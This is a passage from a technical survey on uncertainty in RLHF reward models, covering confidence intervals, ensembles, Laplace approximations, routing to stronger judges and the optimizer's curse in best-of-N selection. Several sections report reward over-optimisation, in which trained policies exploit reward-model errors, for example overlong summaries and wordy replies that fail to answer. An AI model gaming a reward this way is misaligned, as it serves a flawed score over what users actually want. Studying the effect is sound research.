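The theorem behind the intervals assumes that the number of features stays fixed while the number of comparisons grows without limit. The PRISM fit has 2,048 features and about 33,800 training comparisons, a feature-to-comparison ratio of 0.06. The simulations that tested the intervals had five unknown weights and at most 600 comparisons, which gives a ratio of 0.008 at 600, so they provide little evidence about the intervals' coverage in the PRISM fit.

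Sur and Candès (2019), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, showed that when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations, maximum likelihood overstates the size of effects and its estimates vary more than the classical formula predicts. With many weights to adjust, the model can fit some of the noise in the data as if it were real preference. This makes the recorded choices look more predictable than they are, which the model represents with larger reward differences.

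At a ratio of 0.06, this source alone has a small effect. For independent comparisons, normally distributed features and modest reward differences, the estimated differences are about 6% too large to a first-order approximation. Standard errors computed from the fitted model are about 3% too small, which would reduce 95% coverage to about 94% (own calculation). The inflation applies to all differences alike, so it does not change which response ranks higher. But the effective ratio in PRISM is higher than 0.06, because the six pairs from one prompt contain only three independent feature differences.

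The number of features also sets a minimum width for the interval. If every β is 1, the variance of an estimated reward difference, averaged over pairs like those in the training data, is at least 4d/n, where d is the number of features. For PRISM this minimum is 0.24, which gives a standard error of 0.49 and a half-width of 0.96. If a typical β were 0.5, the half-width would be at least 1.9 (own derivation). So even a correct interval that includes the covariance term would leave many pairs undecided. The published half-width of 1.16 for a difference may be too wide for some pairs, but it cannot be ten times too wide on average for pairs like PRISM's unless β is typically far above 1.

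A developer can measure the combined effect by simulation. The developer treats the fitted model as the truth, repeatedly simulates new choices for the same raters and pairs, refits the model each time, and counts how often the intervals contain the known values. Coverage well below 95% means the model has too many weights for the data. Compressing the features or penalizing large weights helps, but a penalty pulls the estimates towards zero, so the interval has to allow for that bias.

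### A choice model that is wrong

The standard formula uses the information matrix I for two different quantities. One is how fast the average push changes as the weights move, which we can call H. The other is the variance of a single push, which we can call J. They are equal only if the model's choice probabilities are correct. In general, the covariance matrix of the weights is

H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n.

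Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because J lies between two copies of H⁻¹. If H = J, it reduces to the usual I⁻¹/n. Clustered standard errors come from a version of it in which J is computed from log-likelihood gradients summed over each rater's comparisons.

The sandwich standard error corrects the width of an interval but not its centre. When the model is wrong, the estimate converges to the weights whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, on average over the compared pairs. Suppose a single feature has a true weight of 1, and half of the pairs differ by 1 in that feature and half by 3. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model 90% of the time and its reverse 10% of the time, as in Crowd-BT. A logistic fit then converges to a weight of 0.64, and the sandwich standard error is only 2% larger than the usual one (own calculation). With enough data, the intervals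 from both standard errors exclude the true weight.

The fitted weight also depends on which pairs the raters saw. It would converge to 0.78 if they saw only pairs that differ by 1, and to 0.61 if they saw only pairs that differ by 3 (own calculation). Two developers who showed the same raters different pairs could therefore publish narrow intervals that do not overlap, even with unlimited data.

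Testing predictions on new raters can reveal this kind of error. A developer groups held-out pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's prediction with how often the favoured response won. In this example, the favoured response never wins more than 90% of the time, so predictions of 95% would be visibly too high. The check can miss errors that cancel within a group, as when the model is overconfident about one topic and underconfident about another.

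### Leaving the choice curve unspecified

Another remedy is to stop assuming the logistic curve μ. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) allows the probability of a choice to be any non-decreasing function of the reward difference, and learns that function from the data. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the two responses affect the choice only through one number, their reward difference.

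Kallus's goal is to train a language model that earns high rewards without drifting too far from its starting point. For a fixed limit on the drift, the best such model stays the same if all rewards double, or if all responses to one prompt gain the same amount. The unknown scale of the rewards can therefore be absorbed into the unknown curve. The difficulty is to learn the curve and the language model together, for which Kallus proposes three methods:

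- PSPO alternates between improving the language model and fitting the non-decreasing curve that makes the recorded choices most probable.
- OSPO estimates the curve by averaging choices over pairs with similar reward differences. It can return the rewards with the wrong sign, so a final step checks that they correlate positively with the choices.
- RSPO needs no curve. It compares pairs with other pairs, and favours rewards that put a larger difference where the rater chose the first response than where the rater chose the second.

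Kallus tested them on simulated choices from 1,000 pairs and repeated the test 1,000 times. The curve relating reward differences to preferences could depart from the logistic shape by a chosen amount. At the largest departure, a reward difference of 1 gives a preference of only 56%, but a difference of 2 gives 94% (own calculation). All methods did well when the curve was logistic. DPO assumes a logistic curve, and the rewards it achieved fell as the curve departed from that shape. RSPO also degraded, because its practical version uses a logistic loss. OSPO did best throughout, while PSPO was less effective but hardly changed.

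In a second experiment, Kallus trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, on simulated choices for 5,000 prompts. DPO again performed worse as the curve changed, and RSPO was the most stable alternative. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively because there were only four repetitions.

These methods lack much of what a confidence interval needs. If the curve is unknown, a reward difference of one unit no longer means a 73% chance of being preferred. Kallus proves how fast the language model approaches the best one, but does not quantify the uncertainty in any single reward. The learned rewards can still rank candidates for best-of-N, but a lower confidence bound needs a standard error, which the theory does not provide.

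All three methods also assume the same curve for every comparison, which fails when raters differ in β. Kallus discusses a weaker assumption from econometrics, under which the curve may vary freely as long as equally good responses split the choices 50–50. Raters with different positive values of β satisfy it (own inference). For a linear reward, one can then choose the weights that correctly predict the most choices. This recovers the weights up to scale, but the error shrinks in proportion to n^(-1/3) instead of n^(-1/2), so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons instead of four. For more flexible reward models, one can generally learn from the choices only which response is better, not by how much.

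The same slow rate applies to an interval for the curve itself. In *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past*, Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) study people who choose repeatedly between two options, with a probability that rises in an unknown way with their past use of each. They treat each person, not each choice, as an independent observation, and their error shrinks with the cube root of the number of people. An ordinary interval would need an estimate of the curve's slope, which is hard to obtain, so they test each possible value of the probability and keep those that the data do not reject. None of the published work discussed here combines this approach with a reward model that has thousands of features.

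### Features that change during training

The formula covers only the uncertainty in the weights, because Liu and colleagues kept the features fixed. When developers train the whole network, the features also depend on the raters' choices, so another sample of raters would have produced different features.

A small example shows how misleading the usual formula can be in that case. Suppose the true reward depends on accuracy and friendliness, which vary independently with a variance of 1, and 400 comparisons are available. With small reward differences and β = 1, each weight has a standard error of 0.1. Now suppose a network first learns the single combination of the two that best predicts the choices, and we then treat that combination as a fixed feature. If two responses differ only in a way that leaves the combination unchanged, the formula gives an estimated reward difference of zero,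 with an interval of zero width. The correct interval is about ±0.20 if the responses are one unit apart (own calculation).

Splitting the raters solves part of this problem. A developer trains the features on half of the raters, freezes them, and estimates the final weights and their covariance on the other half. The features then don't depend on the choices used for the interval, so the interval correctly measures the uncertainty in the final weights. It still leaves out how much the features would change with other raters or another random start. Ensembles give an idea of that variation by training several networks.

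### Responses unlike the training data

A confidence interval covers sampling error, not how wrong the reward model may be about kinds of response that the raters never saw.

Length is an obvious case in PRISM, which limits responses to 50 words. Within that range, Kirk and colleagues found that additional characters raised a response's score. Suppose the true benefit of a response of L × 50 words is L − L²/4, which rises up to 100 words and then falls. A linear reward fitted to responses of 0 to 50 words has a slope of about 0.75 per 50 words and fits that range well. It predicts that a 200-word response is better than a 50-word one by 2.25, but the true difference is −0.75. With 10,000 comparisons, the 95% interval would run from about 1.96 to 2.54, which excludes the true difference (own calculation).

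The interval widens with distance because the uncertain slope is multiplied by a larger difference in length. But more data from short responses shrinks it around the wrong value. A very wide interval can indicate that a response is unusual, but a narrow one doesn't prove that the reward function still holds.

Liu and colleagues applied their reward model to responses well above PRISM's length range. All four responses in their two printed examples have more than 100 words (own count). The prompts also differ. PRISM asked each participant for two conversations about their values, two about something controversial and only two without guidance, while the AlpacaFarm prompts include ordinary instructions such as writing a review. The intervals for these examples are valid only if the weights learned from short answers also describe how PRISM's raters would judge long ones.

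No calculation on the original data can confirm this. The direct test is to collect new human comparisons of the responses that the reward model will score and check whether its predicted preferences match. A few hundred comparisons would reveal a large error of this kind. The test has to be repeated when the source of the responses changes because, as the survey by Liu and colleagues points out, a language model trained for high reward may start producing responses that were rare or absent in the original data.

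### The PRISM rationality estimates as a test case

The published estimates of rater rationality show how several of these problems can combine. Most of their 95% intervals extend only about 0.005 either side of the estimate, which would be remarkably precise for a measure of how reliable people are.

Even if every comparison counted towards the interval for men, that interval would need a typical reward difference of about 5, far more than in either printed example. Only comparisons made by a group's members provide information about that group's coefficient, so the actual requirement is stricter.

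Large differences are of limited use, though, because choices become predictable once βΔ is far from zero. Whatever the difference, one comparison adds at most 0.44/β² to the information about β (own derivation). The table gives the smallest typical reward difference and the largest typical size of β that would allow each published interval. The figures assume that all 42,306 pairs count, which is generous, and that each group supplied its proportional share (own calculation).

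| Group | Coefficient (95% interval) | Share of participants | Δ at least | Size of β at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45–54 | 0.252 (0.247 to 0.257) | 14% | 10.2 | 0.13 |
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 (0.277 to 0.289) | 13% | 8.8 | 0.15 |
| Men | 0.053 (0.050 to 0.057) | 50% | 7.7 | 0.17 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 (0.004 to 0.014) | 27% | 7.3 | 0.18 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 (0.196 to 0.210) | 61% | 3.5 | 0.38 |

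These limits fit poorly with the coefficients. Raters aged 55 to 64 have a β that is 0.283 higher than that of otherwise similar raters in the reference age group. If the older raters' β is between −0.15 and 0.15, the reference group's β is between −0.43 and −0.13, so raters in the reference group would tend to choose the worse response. It seems more likely that the intervals are too narrow.

This check is not conclusive, because Liu and colleagues did not publish the reward differences for the PRISM pairs, and the two printed examples come from other prompts. The limits also describe averages, and a few raters with β near zero and very large reward differences could supply much of the information. Knowing the root-mean-square reward difference and the distribution of β in the training data would settle whether the intervals follow from the formula.

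Even a correctly computed interval would omit the differences between people with the same profile. If their β varies with a standard deviation of just 0.1, the average of 405 fluent speakers has a standard error of at least 0.005, however many pairs each of them judges. The half-width is then about 0.010, so the interval around the fluency estimate of 0.009 would include zero. For the 197 raters aged 55 to 64, a standard deviation of 0.3 would give a half-width of at least 0.042, seven times the published one, but the coefficient of 0.283 would still be clearly positive (own calculation). The age and familiarity estimates may therefore remain distinguishable from zero after a correction for clustering, but the fluency estimate probably would not.

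The fluency coefficient is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues read it as evidence that better English makes judgements more reliable. But PRISM lists fluent speakers separately from native speakers, who make up 59% of participants, so the coefficient's meaning depends on which group is the reference category. If it is native speakers, the positive coefficient suggests, contrary to their reading, that fluent speakers judge more reliably than native speakers.

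Differences between age groups may partly reflect what people talked about. Kirk and colleagues found that 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were significant at the 99% level, after controlling for the type of conversation. Older participants, for example, discussed elections and travel more. If the reward model fits those topics better, it will give older raters a higher β even if they are no more careful than other raters.

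Resampling whole raters would give more credible intervals. This means drawing 1,396 raters at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs of each rater drawn, refitting both sets of weights on compressed features, and repeating the process several hundred times. The spread of each coefficient across the fits then reflects the dependence within raters and the differences between people with the same profile, but not the effect of topic.

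## Ensembles and Bayesian methods for neural reward models

The confidence intervals that Liu and colleagues derived leave out the uncertainty in features that change during training. Researchers estimate the uncertainty of a whole network in three main ways. They train several networks and measure how much the scores differ, approximate the range of weights that would fit the data nearly as well as the trained weights, or train the network to predict a spread along with each score. Each method produces a number that looks like a standard error, but an interval built from it is not guaranteed to have the stated coverage.

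### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models, often five to twenty, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The seed determines the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training data. The mean of the members' scores is the reward, and their standard deviation measures its uncertainty.

The choice of seed can greatly change a reward model's scores. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models from Gemma-2B-it, a small open language model, on the same roughly 50,000 preference pairs with the same settings. The ten models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman.

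Part of the spread in rewards across an ensemble may not reflect uncertainty, because each member can have a different zero point. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds to the training objective a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

Another remedy is to compute the difference between each member's scores for two responses before measuring the spread. Suppose five members score one response 0.3, 0.7, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9, and score another 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.7. The members' scores for each response vary widely, with a standard deviation of more than 0.6. But every member scores the first response 0.2 or 0.3 higher, so the standard deviation of the differences is only 0.05 (own calculation).

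Even after this correction, the spread across seeds is not a standard error, because it measures how much the result depends on the training procedure, not on which choices the raters happened to make. When a linear reward is fitted by logistic regression, the loss normally has a single minimum, so every seed leads to the same weights. In the earlier example, where 73 of 100 raters preferred the first response, all ensemble members would estimate a weight of 0.99. Their spread would be zero, although the standard error is 0.23 (own derivation).

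Bootstrapping adds the second kind of variation by giving each member a different resample of the data. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) did this by randomly weighting each comparison 2 or 0, separately for each member. In the example with 100 raters, a large bootstrapped ensemble would have a spread of about 0.23, as it should (own derivation).

The variance estimated from a small ensemble is also imprecise. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) puts the relative error of this estimate at √(2/(K − 1)) for K members with normally distributed scores. This is 71% for five members and would still be 32% for twenty (own calculation).

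Larger ensembles need more memory and computation. Banerjee and Gopalan's ten models would have taken up about 90 GB, so they froze most of the network and shared it between members. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to save resources, including putting several linear output layers on a shared network and giving each member its own LoRA adapter, a small trainable correction to weights that otherwise stay fixed. It cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted over-optimisation better than ensembles of linear output layers. Developers can also average the weights of several models into one, but the result no longer gives a spread of scores.

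### The Laplace approximation

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that even LoRA ensembles are burdensome and seeks an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to any trained reward model. Bayesian methods provide one by starting with a prior, a distribution over the weights that represents how plausible they are before any data is seen, and using the comparisons to update it to a posterior.

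The exact posterior of a large network is too hard to compute. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights. Its covariance matrix Σ is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior at those weights. If a small change in a weight makes the fit much worse, the curvature is high and the weight has little uncertainty.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied this to the LoRA weights of a reward model after ordinary training. Let g be the gradient of a response's reward with respect to those weights, which means how fast the reward changes as each weight moves. The variance of the reward is then approximately

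gᵀΣg.

For a linear reward, g is the feature vector φ, so this has the same form as the variance that Liu and colleagues use for a single reward. It also depends on the same arbitrary zero point. The main differences are that Yang and colleagues treat all raters as equally rational and include the prior in Σ.

The prior matters most for unfamiliar responses. If no comparison provides information about some direction of the weights, the variance in that direction stays at its prior value. A response that extends one unit in such a direction has a standard error of at least 1 if the prior variance is 1, and at least 10 if it is 100 (own calculation). The method can therefore flag a response as unlike the training data, but the size of the standard error depends partly on the prior variance the developer chose.

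A 95% interval from the posterior contains the true reward with 95% probability if the prior and the choice model are right. This probability differs from coverage in repeated samples, although the two usually agree when there is plenty of data and few weights, neither of which is true for a language model. The approximation also treats the network as linear around the fitted weights, and the LoRA version treats the frozen weights as known.

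### Heads that predict a mean and a variance

A network can also output the mean and variance of a random reward for each response. Training fits both to maximize the likelihood of the recorded choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues used such a model to detect hidden context. The predicted variance captures aleatoric uncertainty.

The variance that a reward model predicts for a response cannot replace a standard error. The training objective does not force this variance to be large for responses unlike any in the data. Comparisons also provide little information about it, because a high variance and a small difference in means both push choices towards 50–50. For example, a 60% preference fits two fixed rewards that differ by 0.41 about as well as it fits two uncertain rewards whose means differ by 1 and whose standard deviations are each about 2.5 (own calculation).

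Some researchers combine these heads with an ensemble, so that the predicted variances capture aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between members captures epistemic uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a reward model that takes as input a few demonstrations of what a user prefers and infers a distribution over the reward, without changing its weights.

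### Errors that all members share

Disagreement within an ensemble reveals only the errors that differ between members. The members start from the same pretrained language model and learn from the same raters. If those raters tended to reward confident but false answers, every member may learn to do so too.

Suppose the error in each ensemble member's score is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.5. The spread of a large ensemble approaches 0.5, but the error of its mean approaches 1. An interval of 1.96 spreads either side of the mean would contain the true reward 67% of the time. If the individual part were 0.2, coverage would fall to 30% (own calculation). Adding members makes the estimate of the spread more precise but does not bring it closer to the actual error.

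Gleave and Irving found evidence of this problem in models that score summaries. They fine-tuned ensembles from a small version of DeepMind's Gopher language model on 4,096 selected comparisons. Ensembles trained on the comparisons where members disagreed most did no better than those trained on randomly selected ones.

To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities and checked whether members disagreed more where their average prediction was further from the truth. The rank correlation was at most 0.36. Yet the average predictions were well calibrated, so choices given a 70% chance occurred about 70% of the time. Good calibration of this kind is little evidence that the ensemble can distinguish a lack of data from pairs that are truly close.

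Gleave and Irving suspected the shared pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues tested that explanation. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, with different seeds, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out human preferences. On a summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

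In best-of-N selection, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses out of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and chatbot answers. When one model picked the best response, models that shared its pretraining rated the choice higher than models that did not. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore understates the uncertainty about the winning response.

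Ensembles with different pretraining seeds outperformed those with different fine-tuning seeds, and both outperformed single models. But even the more varied ensembles made some errors. Summarisers trained against them wrote summaries that were too long when the reward was general quality and too short when it was factual accuracy. Chatbots overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every ensemble member gave a high score to a wordy reply that failed to answer the question. Pretraining five models is far too expensive for most developers, and it would not help with a bias that comes from the raters.

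### Best-of-N with ensembles and Bayesian rewards

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their main ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters each. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training pairs and later scored the selected responses. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated up to 12,500 responses and compared three ways of combining the members' scores:

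- the mean
- the lowest score that any member gives
- the mean minus λ times the variance, with a penalty strength λ of 0.5.

With clean labels, all three rules, including the mean, raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model. With a quarter of the labels deliberately reversed, the improvement was up to about 75%, but the mean led to over-optimisation at large N, while the two cautious rules did not. In this experiment, taking uncertainty into account helped most when the labels were noisy. Ensembles still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the language model that wrote the responses.

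Yang and colleagues used almost the same design for the Laplace approximation, with the same gold model and a reward model based on a 70-million-parameter language model. They reused one pool of 12,500 responses per prompt instead of generating new candidates for each sample size n. A response ranked i-th from the bottom of the pool is the best of n random draws with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(12,500, n), where C counts combinations. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score for each n.

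Best-of-n selection over-optimised the single reward model at large n. Subtracting a multiple of the Laplace standard deviation or variance from the reward gave considerably better gold scores, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance. An ordinary ensemble also clearly outperformed the single model, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further.

The formula for that combination assumes that the members' errors are independent, so it gives five members with equal variances a joint standard error 2.2 times smaller than one member's. But all members learned from the same comparisons, so errors due to limited data do not average out between them (own inference). If the standard error is too small by a uniform factor, a stronger penalty can compensate, which helps to explain how a badly scaled uncertainty estimate can still improve selection.

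These experiments and those of Eisenstein and colleagues both found that an ensemble is better than one reward model, but they differ on how much over-optimisation remains. The source of the labels may explain the difference. Coste and colleagues and Yang and colleagues took their labels from the same gold model that later judged the responses, so its preferences counted as correct even where they were flawed. Coste and colleagues also reversed some labels, but at random, which did not push all members towards the same flaw. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, which can contain such systematic flaws, and checked the responses for signs of them. Their largest N was 64, so they did not observe selection as extreme as the best of 12,500.

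The rules also differ in how they react to one dissenting member. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from a single formula,

combined reward = −b · log(average of exp(−r/b)),

where r runs over the members' scores and b controls the caution. A very large b gives the mean, and b close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2b, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2b).

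Suppose four members score a response 2 and the fifth scores it −1. The mean is 1.4. With b = 1, the formula gives 0.43 and the variance rule gives 0.50. With b = 0.25, the formula gives −0.60, but the variance rule gives −2.2, which is lower than any member's score (own calculation). A strong variance penalty can therefore penalize a response more than the members' scores justify. Taking the lowest score avoids this but ignores the other four members. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it performed worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation.

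Caution can also reduce risk without improving the average result. Banerjee and Gopalan simulated 1,000 possible responses, with reward estimates whose variances ranged from 3 to 100. They compared an ordinary policy update with one that moved less towards responses with uncertain rewards. Both had an average return of 4.64, but the standard deviation across repetitions was 0.04 for the cautious update and 0.13 for the ordinary one. When the variances ranged only from 70 to 100, the standard deviations were 0.12 and 0.14, because a penalty that is nearly equal for all responses hardly changes the choice. The simulation drew errors independently for each response, so it did not include errors shared between responses.

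### How RewardUQ compares the methods

Most of these experiments test one kind of uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* compares four, and each gives a reward and an uncertainty for every response.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Members |
|---|---|---|
| ENS-MLP | Small networks that read fixed features and start from different random weights | 20 |
| ENS-LoRA | Separate LoRA adapters, each with its own output layer | 8 |
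| MCD-DPO | Random removal of some features each time a model trained with DPO scores a response | 20 |
| BAY-LIN | Laplace approximation for one linear output layer on fixed features | 1 |

MCD-DPO computes a reward from how much DPO training raised or lowered the probability of a response, and repeats this 20 times with different features removed. The spread of the resulting rewards depends on the removal rate, which the developer chooses.

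The researchers trained the models on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. Some models started from Qwen 3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork-Reward-V2, versions of Qwen 3 with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. To limit compute, the researchers ran ENS-LoRA and MCD-DPO only on models of at most 4 billion parameters.

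*RewardUQ* calls a prediction true if the better response has the higher estimated reward, and confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Every pair is thus confident and true, confident and false, unconfident and true, or unconfident and false. Let w be the share of true predictions, CT the share of all pairs that are confident and true, and CF the share that are confident and false. The ranking score is

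CT/(w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF/((1 − w) + 0.2w).

The score rises with confidence in correct predictions and falls with confidence in mistakes. A model with w = 80%, CT = 50% and CF = 5% scores 0.46. With zero-width intervals, all of the same model's predictions would be confident and it would score 0.40. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 0.62 with zero-width intervals (own calculation). Better predictions alone can therefore raise the score, even when the intervals give no useful information about uncertainty.

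A test that counts a prediction as confident only when the two rewards' intervals do not overlap ignores the correlation between their errors. Suppose the two rewards have equal standard errors, their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and each interval extends two standard errors either side, as for ENS-MLP and MCD-DPO. The estimated difference must then exceed 8.9 times its own standard error to pass the test (own calculation). For the ensembles, calculating an interval from each member's difference between the two rewards would avoid this without running more models.

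BAY-LIN's intervals depart from the theory in the opposite direction. To save computation, the researchers left the factor μ(1 − μ), which is never more than ¼, out of the curvature. Where the data outweigh the prior, this makes the standard error at most about half the usual Laplace standard error. They then multiplied the smaller standard error by 0.5 instead of 2 to set the interval's half-width. The interval for a single reward therefore extends at most about a quarter of a Laplace standard error on either side, and would contain the true reward about 20% of the time even if the theory were otherwise right. In comparisons between responses, the ignored correlation partly offsets this narrowness. With a correlation of 0.9, the two half-widths add up to about 1.1 correct standard errors of the difference (own calculation).

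The calibration error of the bounds is a weaker test than coverage. For each pair, the researchers use the two responses' intervals to compute the highest possible probability that the first response is preferred. They group pairs by this upper bound and measure how far the first response's win rate exceeds the bound in each group. The error is the average excess across groups, counting groups without an excess as zero. Bounds of 0% and 100% for every pair would therefore give an error of zero. With zero-width intervals, the error would be half the ordinary calibration error, so even a model without an uncertainty estimate could do well (own derivation).

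For Qwen 3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, all methods had a calibration error below 0.1 for their predictions and below 0.01 for their bounds. Across all settings, the calibration error of the bounds typically stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for ENS-MLP on the generic model with 32 billion parameters.

BAY-LIN had the best ranking score in most settings but trailed ENS-MLP after training on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets. Model size and starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models scored higher, though the gains diminished because confident mistakes did not fall as fast as confident correct predictions rose. Starting from Skywork most helped the methods that keep their features fixed. When starting from a generic model, those methods did worse than ENS-LoRA and MCD-DPO, which can adapt their features.

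Skywork's advantage improves accuracy but makes the interval harder to interpret. Skywork was previously trained on 26 million pairs, about 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains, and that training shaped the features that BAY-LIN and ENS-MLP treat as fixed. Their uncertainty estimates therefore leave out any error from the earlier training (own inference). The comparison covers only how well the models predict choices, so it doesn't establish which method would select the best of N responses.

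### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

When a reward model is uncertain about a response, a developer can get better information instead of penalising the response. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sent the pairs their reward model was uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. This judge is more accurate than their reward model but much slower.

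Their reward model reads both responses together and estimates the difference directly. This avoids the arbitrary zero point that, in their view, makes uncertainty about a single reward ill-defined. The uncertainty comes from a Laplace-type covariance for the last layer and grows as a pair becomes less like the training data. If it exceeds a threshold, the judge decides. They aim to flag epistemic uncertainty because a judge cannot do much about a pair on which people disagree.

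Xu and colleagues trained the model on 6,766 human preference pairs and compared this rule with sending the same number of random pairs to the judge. The second test, RM-Bench, includes pairs in which the worse response has the more attractive style.

| Benchmark | Share sent | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
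| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Having the judge decide every pair raised accuracy from 87.3% to 92.3% on RewardBench and from 68.0% to 88.1% on RM-Bench. Sending the judge only the most uncertain 44% of RM-Bench pairs achieved 69% of the RM-Bench gain (own calculation). This took 3,007 seconds, compared with 5,642 for all pairs. It took longer than the 2,615 seconds for random pairs because the judge needed more time for uncertain ones.

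On the hardest RM-Bench pairs, the reward model alone got 44.9% right, which is worse than guessing. Sending the uncertain pairs to the judge raised this to 65.3%, still below the 78.9% the judge reached alone. Some of the remaining mistakes must come from pairs that the reward model got wrong but whose uncertainty was too low for them to be sent to the judge.

The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the combined system to train a language model. That model's win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it decided a similar number of random pairs. Applying the method to best-of-N selection would also require a rule for turning pairwise verdicts into one winner. Comparing all pairs among 128 candidates takes 8,128 comparisons per prompt (own calculation), while a knockout tournament would take 127.

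*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines routing in best-of-N selection, where a language model judges the responses first and some prompts then go to a better evaluator. The researchers tested different ways of choosing which quarter of 500 prompts to send. Choosing by the margin between the judge's scores captured only 5% of the gain available from an ideal choice. A small margin may mean that the judge is unsure, but it may also mean that the responses are about equally good, in which case a second opinion would gain nothing.

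Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval and sending the prompts with the widest intervals for a second opinion captured 26% of the possible benefit. Scoring the same responses repeatedly and sending the prompts with the widest spread in scores worked about as well. Both measures had a correlation of only about 0.26 with the gain from a second opinion, so most of the benefit was not captured. The judge's intervals also have no statistical derivation, and "95%" is just part of the request.

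## Why best-of-N selects the reward model's errors

Even if a reward model's errors average zero for every response, the score of the response that best-of-N selects is too high on average, because an error in a response's favour makes that response more likely to be selected. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. It affects anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate.

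*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the winner's overestimate averages zero or more. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best response, and its true reward is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as that of the truly best response, which averages zero.

If all candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three candidates and 1.54 with ten. Real differences in quality reduce this effect, because a response then often wins by being better rather than by having a large error. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, consider three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The best option wins 73% of the time, and the winner's estimate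 is on average 0.54 standard deviations too high. They had originally published a figure of 0.22.

An error that all candidates share does not affect which one is chosen, because it cancels in the difference between any two rewards. The winner's overestimate is therefore smaller when the candidates' errors are positively correlated.

### Equal Gaussian errors slow the gain but never reverse it

Now suppose that the candidates differ in quality, and that true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimated rewards then have variance 2, and the highest of 128 averages √2 × 2.59, or about 3.7. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from the true rewards, so on average half of a high estimate is true reward and the other half is error. The selected candidate's true reward therefore averages about 1.8. A reward model without errors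 would average 2.6 with the same number of candidates, and would need only about 19 to average 1.8 (own calculation).

In general, if true rewards have variance s² and errors have variance e², the winner's true reward exceeds the average by

m · s² / √(s² + e²),

where m is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Larger errors make this gain smaller, but m always increases with N, so the gain does too. Gao and colleagues derived the underlying relation between true and estimated reward, and concluded that the falls they had measured must have another cause.

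Linear reward models behave similarly when the candidates' features are normally distributed and the true reward is linear in the same features. The expected true reward is then a straight-line function of the estimated reward, even if the errors are correlated with quality. More candidates always help if the line slopes upwards, while selection does harm from N = 2 onwards if it slopes downwards. The true reward therefore never rises first and then falls as N grows (own derivation).

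### Errors that make the true reward fall

The winner's average true reward rises and then falls as N grows only if the errors follow a different pattern. The table gives this average for three invented reward models (own calculation). True rewards follow a standard normal distribution unless stated otherwise.

- Equal errors: every score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1.
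- Uneven errors: a tenth of the responses have an error with a standard deviation of 3, whatever their quality, and the reward model scores the rest perfectly.
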